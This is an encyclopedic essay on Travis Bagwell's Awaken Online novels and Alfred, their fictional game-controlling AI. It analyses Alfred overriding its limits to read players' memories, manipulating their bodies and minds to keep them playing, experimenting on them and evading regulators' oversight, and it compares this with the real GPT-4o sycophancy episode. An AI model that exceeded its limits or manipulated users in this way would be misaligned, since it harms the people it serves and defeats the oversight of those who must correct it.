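# Awaken Online and Alfred, the AI that runs the game

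## The series, its genre and its fictional game

*Awaken Online* is a series of science fiction novels by Travis Bagwell about a virtual reality game and Alfred, the artificial intelligence that runs it. Bagwell published the first book, *Catharsis*, in July 2016 and the fifteenth, *Crucible*, in March 2026. Much of the story takes place inside the game, where a bullied teenager named Jason raises the dead, ends up ruling a city of them and becomes the player everyone else fears. Alfred's designers, who work for a fictional company named Cerillion Entertainment, gave it goals and limits on how to pursue them. Alfred breaks one of those limits by reading players' memories, so the story follows how the game affects its players as well as what they do in it.

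### What LitRPG is

Bagwell writes LitRPG, short for "literary role-playing game". LitRPG novels are ordinary prose fiction, but their worlds run on the rules of a role-playing game, with levels, statistics and quests, and the characters know it. The name misleads people, and in Publishers Weekly's *LitRPG Goes Mainstream* (2024), Matt Dinniman, author of the popular *Dungeon Crawler Carl* series, complains that many expect an interactive book in which the reader picks what happens next.

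Many fans want to see the numbers too. Conor Kostick, a novelist who heads the British LitRPG imprint Level Up, explains in Level Up's *What is LitRPG?* that for them the text has to give a character's current statistics and abilities "as an aside from the narrative voice". An invented example shows how this works. A young mage kills a wolf. Most fantasy novels would describe the fight and move on. Here the narration breaks off for a notice:

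> Wolf slain: +40 experience. You have reached level 3. You have 5 attribute points to spend.

The mage sees the same notice as the reader and has to decide whether to put points into strength, which might help in the next fight at close quarters, or into intelligence, which might allow one more spell. Quest notices create similar decisions in the plot, since they state a task and a reward but the character has to work out how to complete the task.

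Kostick compares the pleasure of this to watching someone else play a game on a streaming site. He also has a shrewd commercial explanation for it. Companies that run online games don't want customers to finish, so they put hours of repetitive work between a player and the next good part, and a novel can skip those hours. The same commercial pressure is part of Bagwell's plot. According to the summary on the fan wiki TV Tropes, Alfred is instructed to make a game that keeps people playing.

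Fans regularly argue about how many statistics a book needs. MMOHuts' *What is LitRPG, and Why Do I Like It?* distinguishes "hard" or "crunchy" LitRPG, which prints the statistics, from "soft" LitRPG, which leaves them out. Others call the soft kind GameLit. *Catharsis* includes plenty of statistics. The reviewer in The Cambridge Geek's *Awaken Online* liked following Jason's progress but felt slightly overwhelmed by them. Carl Slaughter's *Travis Bagwell's Awaken Online Series* collects reader comments praising the books, including one from a reader who had never read LitRPG and hadn't played a game in ten years, and who thought the software prompts fitted seamlessly into the story.

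### The genre in 2016, and Bagwell's way into it

The word "LitRPG" came from Russia, which explains its odd word order. Kostick remarks that an English speaker would more naturally have said "RPGLit". Eksmo, Russia's largest publishing house, began a series under the LitRPG label in 2013. Magic Dome Books, the main translator of Russian LitRPG into English, credits the name to the series' producer, Alex Bobl, who suggested it while brainstorming with the novelist Vasily Mahanenko and an Eksmo editor, Dmitry Malkin. In a statement added to LitRPG Reads' *What is LitRPG?* in January 2017, Magic Dome traced the Russian wave to *The Legendary Moonlight Sculptor*, a Korean web novel about a labourer who makes a career of crafting inside an online game. Translations reached Russia around 2010 and led to a burst of fan fiction.

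By 2015 English translations of the Russian books were on sale, and writers in English had started writing their own. Aleron Kong's series *The Land* began that year. Cosimo Yap's *The Gam3* and J. A. Hunter's *Viridian Gate Online* both began in 2016, as did *Awaken Online*. Joseph Bottum, a professor, read about thirty LitRPG novels for an essay, probably in the summer of 2016. Brandywine Books' *The Pure Fun of LitRPG* quotes his count of well over a thousand titles on Amazon, around 90 percent of them available only as e-books, and 90 percent of those self-published. Bottum enjoyed the novels he read but had yet to find one that was well written.

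According to the early first-person biography on LibraryThing's *Travis Bagwell* page, Bagwell was an attorney in Austin, Texas, who played video games at night and had long wanted to write fiction. He had read nearly every LitRPG book then in existence, and when he ran out, he decided to try writing one himself. *Catharsis* was his first novel. Bookwormex's *Awaken Online* review lists it as 426 pages long, published on 23 July 2016 through CreateSpace, then Amazon's self-publishing service for printed books. Bagwell's Goodreads profile now calls him a "recovering attorney".

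The biography also says that he "cut his teeth" on Ernest Cline's novel *Ready Player One* and the *Caverns and Creatures* books, and that his favourites in Japanese comics and animation were probably *Sword Art Online* and *Log Horizon*. Three of these four are about life inside a virtual game world, and the two Japanese titles belong to the tradition of stories about VRMMOs, massively multiplayer online games that people play in virtual reality. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *VRMMORPG* entry, that abbreviation originated in *Sword Art Online*. In that story, the game's creator locks thousands of players inside, and anyone whose character dies, or who tries to log out, dies in reality. The players in *Log Horizon* are also stranded, but they come back to life after each death. The game's own inhabitants don't, and as they begin to show signs of real sentience, the players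 have to work out what they owe them.

Bagwell kept the immersive world but let players leave it. Jason logs out, goes about his wrecked life and logs back in, so any threat from the game has to come from what it does to people who are free to leave. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction instead calls the series "a darker take with many similarities to Overlord", a Japanese story about a player who finds himself living as an immensely powerful skeleton and slowly loses his attachment to human morality. That comparison is reasonable for Jason but leaves out Alfred. So does the entry's further judgement that Western novels of this wave focus more on numbers and long-term power fantasy than on philosophical questions. One of the three plotlines in *Catharsis* is about the making of the AI, and The Cambridge Geek was impressed that a book of this kind took on the ethics of a machine that reads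 people's brains to entertain them.

### The books in order

The series has eight main novels about Jason and several branches about other players. Bagwell calls the shorter branch books "side quests", a gaming term for optional tasks off the main path. Book Series in Order's *Travis Bagwell Books In Order* and Fantastic Fiction list the same publication years for the first fourteen books.

| Title | Published | Strand | Main character |
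|---|---|---|---|
| *Catharsis* | 23 July 2016 | Main novel 1 | Jason |
| *Precipice* | 17 March 2017 | Main novel 2 | Jason |
| *Retribution* | 2017 | Side quest | Riley |
| *Evolution* | 2018 | Main novel 3 | Jason |
| *Apathy* | 26 July 2018 | Side quest | Eliza |
| *Dominion* | 2019 | Main novel 4 | Jason |
| *Unity* | 2019 | Side quest | Frank |
| *Ember* | 2019 | Tarot trilogy 1 | Finn Harris |
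| *Flame* | 2020 | Tarot trilogy 2 | Finn Harris |
| *Inferno* | 2020 | Tarot trilogy 3 | Finn Harris |
| *Hellion* | 2021 | Main novel 5 | Jason |
| *Happy* | 7 December 2021 | Stand-alone | Dominic Hart |
| *Armageddon* | 2022 | Main novel 6 | Jason |
| *Timeless* | 1 September 2023 | Main novel 7 | Jason |
| *Crucible* | 1 March 2026 | Main novel 8 | Jason |

Other listings number the books differently. *Crucible* is number 8 in Goodreads' *Awaken Online* listing, number 12 on the page for Audible's *Crucible* and number 15 in Book Notification's *Travis Bagwell* list. All three numbers are defensible, because the lists count different things. Goodreads counts the main novels, and Book Notification counts everything. Audible's number fits the scheme at Fantastic Fiction, which gives whole numbers to the Tarot books and *Happy* but numbers *Retribution*, *Apathy* and *Unity* 2.5, 3.5 and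 4.5.

*Crucible* came out two and a half years after *Timeless*. In between, Bagwell published the first two books of an unrelated series, *Hollow* (2024) and *Roadtrip* (2025). Some readers on Audible and Goodreads complain that *Crucible* ends on a severe cliffhanger and are waiting for the next volume, though one Audible listener took it for the end of *Awaken Online*. Book Notification lists no release date for another volume.

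### The game and the people around it

The Cambridge Geek places the story in the relatively near future, when headsets provide full immersion and the rich still bully the poor at private schools. The game Awaken Online is the most eagerly awaited use of the new headsets. Players enter a fantasy world of rival cities, magic and meddling gods. Each of several gods chooses one player as a champion. The novels call this player an Avatar, though in gaming the word usually means any figure a player controls.

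A single AI, Alfred, runs the whole game world. Alfred's role, called "AI controller" in the novels, includes adapting the game to each player to make it as fun as possible. According to TV Tropes, a character's growth depends so heavily on individual circumstances that nobody knows all the possibilities, including the developers at Cerillion Entertainment. The developers ask players to keep their discoveries to themselves, because much of what works for one person won't work for another. The non-player characters (NPCs), which software controls, also have more individuality than the stock guards and shopkeepers of an ordinary game.

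Cerillion has a lot at stake in that product. By the third main novel, *Evolution*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a real US regulator, is watching for the company to make a mistake, and by *Crucible* the heroes are targeting its monopoly over the game. It is less clear whether Alfred is on the heroes' side. Ryan Denson, who reviewed *Crucible* on Goodreads in March 2026, thinks Alfred is clearly both Jason's ally and the ultimate antagonist of the series.

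Jason starts out as a powerless scholarship student at an expensive private school where, according to TV Tropes, staff and pupils make his life miserable. His parents, both environmental attorneys, are seldom home. On the day the game launches, the school expels him, and his parents throw him out. He logs in angry, takes up dark magic and finds that he is good at murder, killing his way through a city with an army of zombies. The publisher's description on Simon & Schuster's site includes the line "he might just be the villain", and within the game he is. By the end of *Catharsis* he is regent of the Twilight Throne, whose citizens are nearly all undead.

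His enemy is Alex, a rich and popular classmate who helped get him expelled. Alex got into the game before its release and became its strongest player under the name Alexion. He passes for a hero in the game and later serves the goddess of light. According to TV Tropes, he kills pets and blackmails his girlfriend outside the game, and his father, who helped push the game to launch, spends heavily to cover up for him. A LibraryThing reviewer enjoyed seeing the decent boy play the monster while Alex, the real monster, represents the Light.

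Alex forces his girlfriend, Riley, to back up his lies about Jason. She leaves Alex, joins Jason in the game as an archer and eventually becomes Jason's partner outside it too. Frank, Jason's best friend, completes the group. Eliza, who first appears in the third main novel, is a student whose parents have decided she will go to medical school. An irritating god known as the Hippie makes her his Avatar. Dominic Hart, the Avatar of air, has terminal cancer and cannot pay for treatment when a university clinic offers him the game as therapy.

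Claire and Robert watch all this from the company's control room. They react differently in a short excerpt from *Catharsis* that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Travis Bagwell* page. When something is about to happen in Lux, the city where Jason begins, Claire frowns and Robert goes to make popcorn. Two books later, Claire comes across evidence of Alfred's part in an incident that leaves two people dead in the real world and Jason standing over them with a knife.

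Finn Harris, the hero of the Tarot trilogy, is much older than the other players and knows far more about software. He is a retired programmer who worked for Cerillion. Almost ten years before *Ember* begins, code he had written failed and a self-driving car crashed, killing his wife, Rachael, and leaving him in a wheelchair. He has lived in seclusion ever since. His daughter Julia persuades him to play, partly to draw him out of his grief and partly because she thinks something strange is happening in the game and he knows how Cerillion works.

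## Catharsis (2016): how Alfred goes beyond its instructions

*Catharsis* opens 687 days before the game goes on sale. In Chapter 1, Claire Thompson, who runs trials of the game for Cerillion, records a video for the board of directors. She explains what the directors want from Awaken Online, what Alfred's instructions are, and what should stop it from hurting anybody. Most of the trouble in the book stems from something in this speech.

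### The directives and the override

Claire reminds the board that the project's main aim was a simulation that would draw players in and make them want to keep playing. Alfred's primary directive is therefore to "encourage players to spend more time playing", with no requirement that they have fun. The reviewer at The Cambridge Geek took the AI's purpose to be giving players the greatest fun. This is an easy mistake to make because Claire also hopes for an engaging game with a healthy balance between realism and practical features, but that hope isn't part of Alfred's directive.

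Secondary directives limit how far Alfred can interface with the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and with "the parts of the brain that control memory". Claire gives these as one example of the game's safety protocols. She then plays down the danger, telling the board that nobody has written software that could reach those areas and that the team isn't certain the headsets could do it anyway. Yet a moment earlier she described the AI controller as still in its infancy and said the team expected it to grow and adapt. Cerillion is relying partly on the directives and partly on Alfred's inability to break them, but Alfred may become able to as it grows.

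According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, which has the fullest account of what happens next, Alfred can't work out how to keep people playing unless it knows what they want, so it overrides the secondary directive and goes into their memories to find out. If a player quit after an hour, the game's records would look much the same whether the player was bored, frightened or called to dinner. Each reason calls for a different response from whoever designs the next quest, and the player's memories would show which one it was.

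The words "primary" and "secondary" suggest why Alfred overrides the limit on using players' memories. Suppose Alfred expects a player to stay for two more hours if it designs a quest from behaviour in the game, and for four if it uses the player's memories. If the limit is a true prohibition, Alfred can't choose the four-hour quest. If the limit merely ranks below the goal, Alfred reads the memories because the player will stay longer. Claire doesn't tell the board which kind of limit her team has built. The override makes sense if it was the kind that ranks below the goal, or if Alfred had become able to switch off a true prohibition.

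According to TV Tropes, once Alfred knows what troubles its players, it builds missions and quests to help them with their personal problems. It also manipulates their physiology so that they need fewer breaks. Both serve the primary directive, though one seems kind and the other sinister, because players stop playing when they take off the headset, whether they are bored or need the bathroom.

It is less clear whether the bodily changes also break a rule. The designers let the headset act quite aggressively on players' senses. A Goodreads reviewer who runs the blog The Weatherwax Report explains that they included pain to discourage players from charging carelessly into battle, and that players can turn it down but never off. Claire tells the board that the safety protocols should keep the game from harming its users, but someone still has to decide whether suppressing a player's need for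 a break counts as harm, and Alfred decides before anyone else does.

Some of Alfred's discoveries are benign. TV Tropes credits it with developing remarkably fast ways for humans to learn. But according to the wiki, when Alfred doesn't know something, it either reads the answer from players' minds or experiments on them.

### The trials and the argument over release

The first people Alfred can learn from are 100 volunteers aged 18 to 35, half men and half women. They walk into small bare rooms, each with a reclining chair, a coffee table and a black helmet. Some put the helmet on without hesitating. Claire grins excitedly as she watches them on a wall of screens.

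These trials are separate from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regular safety evaluation. Cerillion's board asked for them, partly to test new features and partly to give the company a benchmark for answering the regulator's questions. The arrangement is sensible enough, but Cerillion will learn of any problem before the regulator does and will have nearly two years to address it before launch.

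Bagwell tells this story in short passages at the start of chapters, alternating with Jason's. In a 2021 LibraryThing review, Andorion explains that Claire runs the tests and Robert is one of the engineers responsible for the game. Their passages begin long before launch day and gradually catch up with Jason's. One Goodreads reviewer found them boring and skipped them, but went back to read them all once Jason had started playing, and ended up fond of Robert. Without these passages, the book reads rather differently, as the story of a lonely boy who happens to find a game that suits him perfectly.

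According to the Weatherwax reviewer, the override happens during these trials. Alfred begins ignoring protocols and getting into players' memories, and the developers become nervous. Claire protests against releasing the game because nobody knows how far Alfred can control players' minds and bodies. Her colleague argues the other way and eventually wins. (The reviewer had forgotten his name and left a blank for it, but this is Robert.)

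On the evidence available to them, Claire has a better argument than Robert. Her objection is about what Alfred might be able to do, so it holds even if no one has been harmed. A trial with a hundred volunteers can't settle that question for a system that will keep adapting after the public starts playing. Robert still has a point, because if Alfred's quests help people with their problems and its methods speed up their learning, holding the game back would deny people those benefits.

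Alex's father also has a private reason for wanting the launch. He knows that something is badly wrong with his son, and TV Tropes describes him as worried enough to push the game through "not despite but because of evidence that the AI 'fixes' people". He wants to buy because he believes Alfred can change people. Claire believes this too, but she considers it a reason to stop.

His own son, Alex, gives him little reason for his hopes. Alex was in the beta test, so Alfred has had longer to influence him. Yet on the morning of the launch, Alex trips Jason in calculus class and warns him to stay away from Riley. *Choosing Evil Over Good (and Having a Blast!)* (Tubbs, 2018) still describes Alex as being as broken and sadistic as some of the worst people in fiction. TV Tropes contributors also seem to doubt that the father's hopes will be met.

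### Jason's first playthrough

Readers see Alfred's methods up close through Jason. The rest of the first chapter supplies the memories that Alfred will later use. On launch day, 1 October 2076, Jason's parents leave on a business trip. Forgetting that he is still in bed, they shut down the apartment's network, which turns off his alarm. He reaches school more than an hour late and hears an administrator, Ms. Abrams, excuse Alex for being late too, but she gives Jason detention.

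When Alex trips Jason, the teacher starts to speak, looks at Alex and goes back to the whiteboard. The other students call Jason "Welfare", a nickname Alex started. In front of Ms. Abrams his pulse races, his mouth goes dry and he stammers. By the end of the chapter he can't decide which is worse, that people at the school are so cruel or that he just stands there and takes it. He wants revenge, but he also wants to be someone who acts.

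The game starts doing this at once. Narilka, another reviewer on LibraryThing, recalls that *Catharsis* gives Jason a highly customised introduction, in which the AI picks up on his emotional state and memories to help define his character's class, the kind of fighter or magician he will be. The Weatherwax reviewer adds that Alfred itself decided to tie magic to players' personalities. Jason gets dark magic, and the publisher's description on Simon & Schuster's site says, fairly, that he finds himself "pushed down a path he didn't expect".

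Jason still has to make the choices. In Lux, the city where he begins, the nobles are hiding their ruler's death and plotting to let a rival city buy Lux. According to TV Tropes, anyone who exposes the conspiracy and breaks the deadlock gets a chance at the throne. Whether Alfred wrote this quest for Jason or only let him find it, it suits him well, because he is a scholarship student whose school covers up for the rich. His tactics are ingenious. He dresses a zombie as the leader of his horde to draw attacks, and hides feral zombies in buildings where he expects his enemies to go. Tubbs admires him as a strategist who wins by thinking. Neither the nobles nor the developers are prepared for him.

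Dark magic also cools Jason's emotions, according to TV Tropes. He panics at school but stays calm in the game. This effect reaches beyond the game, because the emotions are Jason's own and the headset is acting on his brain. Bradley, a novelist who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2022, noticed something similar, writing that the AI "can increase certain tendencies" in people while they play.

At school Jason can usually talk freely only to Frank, but in the game he has two companions who seem to understand him. One is a god of darkness, who becomes his mentor and turns out to be sympathetic. The other is a cat he gets on with immediately, which is oddly expressive and, according to The Cambridge Geek, sarcastic. They seem to understand him because Alfred, as Claire tells the board, controls all of the game's processes and manages its non-player characters. The god's sympathy therefore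 comes from a system that has access to Jason's memories and an instruction to keep him playing. The cat has an even closer connection to Alfred. TV Tropes records a speech in which it declares "I am this world", which makes sense only if Alfred is speaking through it.

TV Tropes credits the game with a real improvement in Jason. With an outlet for his anger and a mentor who listens, he relaxes, shows his aunt some gratitude and forgives his parents. Sources disagree about whether he feels guilty for killing. According to the wiki, he is mildly surprised to feel no remorse for the masses he has killed, though he is ashamed of having lost control. ChuckMChuck, on LibraryThing, thinks he does feel guilty, even knowing that the game isn't real, but doesn't stop to mope. Tubbs worries because Jason's necromancy is driven by anger and a desire for revenge and power, which also lead people to evil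 outside games. Tubbs also thinks Jason is wrong to believe he is playing somewhere relatively safe.

The same game can make Jason gentler with his aunt and reward him for massacring a city, and either outcome satisfies Alfred's primary directive as long as Jason keeps logging in. He does keep logging in. By now he has lost his school and his home, and the Weatherwax reviewer points out that he collects items in the game to sell for real money, so Alfred's hold on him is partly financial.

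Near the end, Jason defeats Alex's forces and becomes regent of the undead city, with a new spell for raising its dead inhabitants. He also confronts Alfred, who makes him a proposition. According to the second novel's description on the website of its publisher, Aethon Books, Jason is still debating days later whether to enter the game again and is unsure that he should accept.

### Does Alfred have its own agenda?

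By this point Alfred may seem to have formed an agenda of its own. This could mean that it is pursuing the goal Cerillion gave it by means Cerillion forbade, or that it has acquired goals nobody gave it.

Most of the book fits the first reading. Claire states the goal in the opening pages, and the reading of memories, the tailored quests and the bodily changes all plausibly add to the time people spend playing. Even the kindness fits if players come back to a game that makes them feel better. TV Tropes lists both Alfred and Jason under "Loophole Abuse", its heading for characters who exploit gaps in the rules, which also fits because a character looking for gaps is still working from the rules.

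A real system can also go wrong in roughly this way without any agenda. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and found that it had begun flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, so OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The testers were in a similar position to Claire's. Training had made GPT-4o more likely to give pleasing answers, but unlike Alfred, it had no single explicit goal and didn't override a directive in order to please people. It also had no lasting self that could plan across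 millions of conversations and no access to its users' brains, so it had to rely on what they told it.

Tubbs's description of an AI that becomes "more sentient and unpredictable" as the story unfolds supports the second reading. That description may be right, but an AI can be unpredictable without having new goals. Alfred would surprise its designers just as much by finding new ways to reach the old one. The cat's speech is also weaker evidence than it sounds. "I am this world" grandly restates what Claire told the board on the first day, that Alfred runs everything in the game from the ground up. The line suggests that Alfred has a sense of itself, but that doesn't mean it wants something new.

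The proposition is harder to explain away. Jason is already playing a great deal, and after the confrontation he stays out of the game for days. If Alfred cares only about playing time, bargaining with him is a strange risk. Perhaps Alfred expects the offer to bring more playing time later, or perhaps it has little choice because Jason has worked out too much. A decisive test would require a player who needed to play less. If Alfred helped that player leave, it would have a goal that Cerillion never gave it. Jason doesn't provide the test, because in *Catharsis* he gets better and keeps playing. The first reading explains nearly everything in the novel, and only the proposition makes the second a serious possibility.

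Reviewers have mostly liked this uncertainty. Andorion praised the handling of the AI because it had so far avoided the "usual hackneyed AI tropes", and admitted to having no idea where Bagwell was going with it. TV Tropes treats Alfred as more familiar, listing it under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", the site's heading for artificial minds that go wrong. The premise is familiar, since plenty of fictional machines have broken a rule to carry out an order, but what follows is less so. Alfred breaks into a teenager's memories and uses what it finds there to give him a sympathetic teacher and a cat, which raises the ethical questions that impressed The Cambridge Geek.

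## From Precipice to Timeless (2017 to 2023): influence on players and attempts at oversight

Jason goes back into the game in *Precipice* (2017). In a review for Bookwormex, David Ben Efraim describes some debates with Alfred before Jason concludes that a regent has a duty to his city. The city, the Twilight Throne, needs him partly because its undead citizens can't have children, so someone has to find another way to keep it populated. Jason played to escape his life in *Catharsis*, but he is now responsible for subjects who are all controlled by Alfred.

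In the books that follow, Alfred finds similar leverage over other players. People outside the game start asking what Alfred is doing to the players, and one of these outsiders eventually tries to destroy the game world.

### Riley, Eliza and Frank

*Retribution* follows Riley over the few days between the second and third main novels. She expected school to improve once she had stood up to Alex, but girls there torment her and she feels powerless to stop them. While Jason is away, she pursues a quest that came with a strange bow, and the quest takes her to a city of mages and a large final fight. Narilka, who reviewed several of the books on LibraryThing, enjoys watching the game turn its players into "better versions of themselves" in unconventional ways. Narilka thinks that by *Evolution*, the confidence they gain as players is also helping them in the real world.

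Eliza, the reluctant medical student in *Apathy*, has hardly played games before and wants a break from studying. A god called the Hippie sends her on a series of strange, apparently unrelated quests, and she becomes more confident as she completes them. This is an odd way for the game to help her, since the god decides her future without asking her, which is what other people already do to her.

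Frank feels that Jason and Riley have left him behind. In *Dominion* he fares so badly that Jonathan Miles, a reviewer on Goodreads, thought the game only confirmed his self-hatred. *Unity* then sends him into the mountains to learn the secrets of his shape-changing class, and according to TV Tropes he comes to terms with the feelings that were holding him back. He also falls in love with Silver, a character in the game. A Goodreads reviewer reports that by *Armageddon* he worries constantly that she will die for good. The system that controls Silver has an instruction to keep Frank playing, and his love for her gives him a strong reason to do so.

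A reader's review on Bookrastinating, *Review of 'Awaken Online' on 'Goodreads'*, describes the game's AI as working to resolve players' emotional problems outside the game. A counsellor offering this would have to explain the method first and accept a refusal. Riley agrees to a quest about a bow, Eliza to an evening off and Frank to some training in the mountains, but nobody asks them whether the AI may search their memories to find the causes of their pain.

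The improvements may not last, either. André Mello, who loves the series, complained on Goodreads that most of the characters in *Armageddon* lose their earlier development and spend half the book regaining it. Another reviewer there found Eliza timid again and Frank drinking and sulking. Both blamed the writing, and they are probably right. Still, Alfred has no particular reason to finish helping the players. Conor Kostick remarked that companies running online games don't want customers to finish, and the same applies to this kind of help.

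One reviewer of the same novel says that by this point Jason can't explain why he is still playing. Another worries about his mind because he has taken in memories from an enemy named Thorn and even from other players, and asks how a personality can stay distinct. Alfred read Jason's memories in *Catharsis*, and if the second reviewer has understood the later books correctly, the game now adds to his memories.

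### Finn Harris and his grief

Finn, the retired programmer of the Tarot trilogy, ought to be harder to influence. The publisher's description of *Hellion* calls him the "father of modern AI". His faulty code led to the death of his wife, Rachael, so he knows the harm that careless programming can do. According to the description of *Ember* on Goodreads, he and his company let their passion "outpace their prudence".

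Alfred starts with Finn's grief, using his emotional state and memories to help decide what kind of mage he will be. It then puts him in a school where students duel to avoid expulsion and teachers will maim a novice to make a point. A manipulative fire god also takes him on. Narilka thinks the game is trying to help Finn but sometimes finds its methods questionable.

Finn does benefit from the game. He comes out of seclusion, plays alongside his daughter Julia, makes a friend and builds an AI assistant in it. According to Lucy Larsen, another Goodreads reviewer, the game puts the language of magic into all other players' brains when they create their characters, while Finn chooses to study it. So a player can refuse to have the language implanted, but Finn can't refuse the use of his memories, because the game draws on them before he knows it is doing so.

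By *Hellion*, Finn rules a city in the desert and hopes to bring back his wife, Rachael. A Goodreads reviewer describes his distress at having to spend, in battle, energy he had saved for her resurrection. This hope would understandably rouse a man who has spent almost ten years waiting to die, but it also gives him a reason to log in that has nothing to do with recovering from her death, and recovery might even weaken that reason. Any Rachael that Alfred produced would presumably be a character made partly from Finn's own memories, and he would have difficulty telling her apart from his wife.

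### Does the game improve Alex?

In his father's mind, the game was supposed to fix Alex. He returns in *Precipice* angry and listless, his reputation ruined by his defeat. In *Dominion*, Jason imprisons him in the Twilight Throne, but allies free him and he escapes on a flying boat. Miles complains that Alex never suffers any consequences. Alfred's work on him has achieved very little after a beta test and four novels.

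*Armageddon* portrays Alex more sympathetically. A rival guild called Death and Taxes strands him and Jason in a city in the sky, where they have to cooperate, and several readers liked how this affected both characters. Jason also sees how Alex's father, the Cerillion chief executive George Lane, talks to his son. A Goodreads reviewer calls it verbal and psychological abuse and says that it makes Jason sympathise with Alex. George, who had hoped a machine would repair his son, was therefore doing some of the damage himself. Najla Zalif writes on Goodreads that in *Timeless*, Alex has just begun to act like "a semi-decent human being" when there is a major twist.

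This is weak evidence for the father's theory. Alex improves after he is forced to rely on someone he has wronged and that person learns how he lives. Alfred supplied the setting, but Alex might have improved as much if the two boys had been stuck on a mountain without Alfred's involvement.

### Two deaths and Claire's report

*Evolution* (2018) opens with Jason leaving the game to find himself holding a knife over two bodies. The dead are two kids who had broken into his house, according to a reviewer of a later novel, and he spends days in jail while the police investigate him for murder. It isn't clear that he killed them. In an exasperated Goodreads review of *Dominion*, Andrew G. reads the story as suggesting that Alfred may be able to take over people's bodies.

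The publisher's description, reproduced in Risingshadow's *Evolution*, calls the game Jason's "only lifeline" after this. Whatever Alfred did that night, Jason now has fewer reasons than ever to take off the headset. That doesn't prove Alfred wanted anyone dead, but its primary directive would give it no reason to regret the outcome.

Claire then finds evidence that Alfred can manipulate players' minds and may have had a direct part in the deaths. The built-in limit failed before the game went on sale, and she lost the argument over releasing it. With no one left to tell inside Cerillion, she goes to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Narilka notes that Claire considers this her duty even though she doesn't have all the facts. She is right not to wait for them, because the only complete record of what happened is presumably Alfred's and people are putting on headsets every day.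 But without those facts, the regulator begins with a suspicion it can't easily prove.

Robert, the engineer who argued for release, does not help Claire. In a passage from the novels that a Goodreads reviewer quotes, she watches Jason's character become one of the undead and compares him with Robert, who has also "grasped hold of something new". Alfred frightens Claire and fascinates Robert, and Cerillion needs both engineers to keep the game running.

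### The hearing in Dominion

By *Dominion* (2019), the CPSC has opened proceedings against Alfred, the AI controller, with the game's future at stake. The case against Alfred is that it affects players' minds, with Jason as the main example. Claire and Robert testify, as do Jason's parents. One Goodreads reviewer complains that the official leading the proceedings and the media portray Jason to the whole world as psychotic.

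Miles wondered why Cerillion called no witnesses and didn't cross-examine Claire or Robert. The publisher's description of the next novel refers to a "committee hearing", which may explain it, since witnesses before a committee usually answer only to its members. Cerillion also has reasons to keep the questioning short, and the same novel contains a clue to what it is hiding. Alex thinks of asking the developers to free him from Jason's prison, and the objection is that this isn't company policy. Andrew G. considers this a continuity error, because earlier books established that the developers lack that sort of control. It may be one, but a company that had lost control of its own game would be wise to hide this by claiming that its policy was not to intervene. Two novels later, one reader was still wondering whether the public would ever get indisputable proof that Alfred is a true AI and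 makes the game's decisions alone.

Jason has things to hide too. He lies to Riley and Frank about the deaths. He also depends on the company whose product is under investigation, first for money and, by *Armageddon*, for a place to live.

Readers disagree more sharply about the testimony of Jason's parents than about anything else in the hearing. Jason responds to it by cutting them out of his life. Narilka was proud of him for standing up to them and called it "a great personal growth moment". Andrew G. saw an addict ruining his relationship with his parents. He points out that they had apologised for how they treated Jason and offered him money, and that Jason privately admits they are right that the game has changed him. In *Catharsis* the game helped Jason forgive his parents. Three novels later, he has the confidence to cut them off when they try to get him out of the game.

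Riley suggests quitting the game, the only check on Alfred that doesn't require evidence, lawyers or access to its servers. Jason talks her out of it, and Andrew G. thinks he does so by making his prospects outside the game sound much worse than they are.

### The psychologist in the dungeon

The hearing settles nothing, and in *Hellion* (2021) the CPSC demands that a psychologist examine Jason. The psychologist, Westley, interviews him inside the game, in a dungeon where Finn is holding Jason prisoner. Jason explains how he got there, and they argue about whether torture matters in a virtual world and how anyone can know that its inhabitants aren't real. These characters can pass the Turing test, meaning that people can't tell them from humans in conversation. Westley becomes involved in Jason's schemes and witnesses the war with Finn. When he reports back to the investigation, he repeats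 Jason's philosophy, according to Ryan Denson on Goodreads.

Denson considers Westley's growth one of the pleasures of the book, but it makes his inspection unreliable. The CPSC wants to know whether Alfred changes people's minds through the headset, and the expert it sends changes his own mind after using one. He may simply have heard good arguments. A reader of the next novel asks whether Alfred's influence was the reason he changed so quickly, and nobody at the CPSC can rule it out. Jason is more careful than the regulator. One reviewer recalls that he arranges part of his plan through his school email so that Alfred won't find out.

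The inquiry stalls, and the case is over by *Armageddon*. A Goodreads reviewer mentions its dismissal and asks what recourse the CPSC or the protest groups still have.

The real CPSC might have had trouble bringing the case. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, asked Brien Lorenze, a nominee to the commission, about products such as AI-powered lawn mowers and toys. Lorenze confirmed that the agency's authority over them lies in their physical components, according to Arnold & Porter's *Senate Begins Process to Approve Nominations* (2026). Sidley's *Don't Touch That Thermostat* (2026) adds that he thought the commission should still consider whether AI features contribute to physical hazards. On that view, a headset that moved a player's arm might qualify, but one that read memories probably wouldn't. The agency also had only one commissioner and couldn't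 hold formal votes. In July the committee backed Lorenze and a second nominee by 15 votes to 13, Product Safety Letter reported, leaving the decision to the full Senate. Alfred's intrusions look more like a matter for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents. It could demand Cerillion's records on memory reading without evidence that anyone had died.

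### The break-in and Gloria Bastion

While the CPSC makes no progress, Finn investigates on his own. At the end of *Hellion* he reveals that his great battle with Jason gave him cover to break into the server room at Cerillion's headquarters. He understands the technology better than any regulator could, but he is a poor substitute for one because he answers to nobody and wants something from the game himself.

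George Lane, the chief executive, and a new head of security question Jason about the break-in at the start of *Armageddon* (2022). Jason swears at them and walks out, saying that Lane needs him and the others more than they need Lane. This is a fair description of Lane's position, because he could shut Alfred down only by giving up the product, which he has never wanted to do.

Players then learn that a worldwide event called Armageddon is set to destroy the game. Some want the reset and others are horrified, and the rival Avatars have to work together to prevent it. Gloria Bastion, who hates the game and has had inside help, turns out to be behind the threat. The novels' reviewers are vague about her job. One calls her an "FCC spokesperson for the moral decency of gaming or whatever", which would mean she works for the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator. The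 CPSC seems more likely, because it has pursued Cerillion since *Evolution*. Another reader wonders whether Claire was passing her information.

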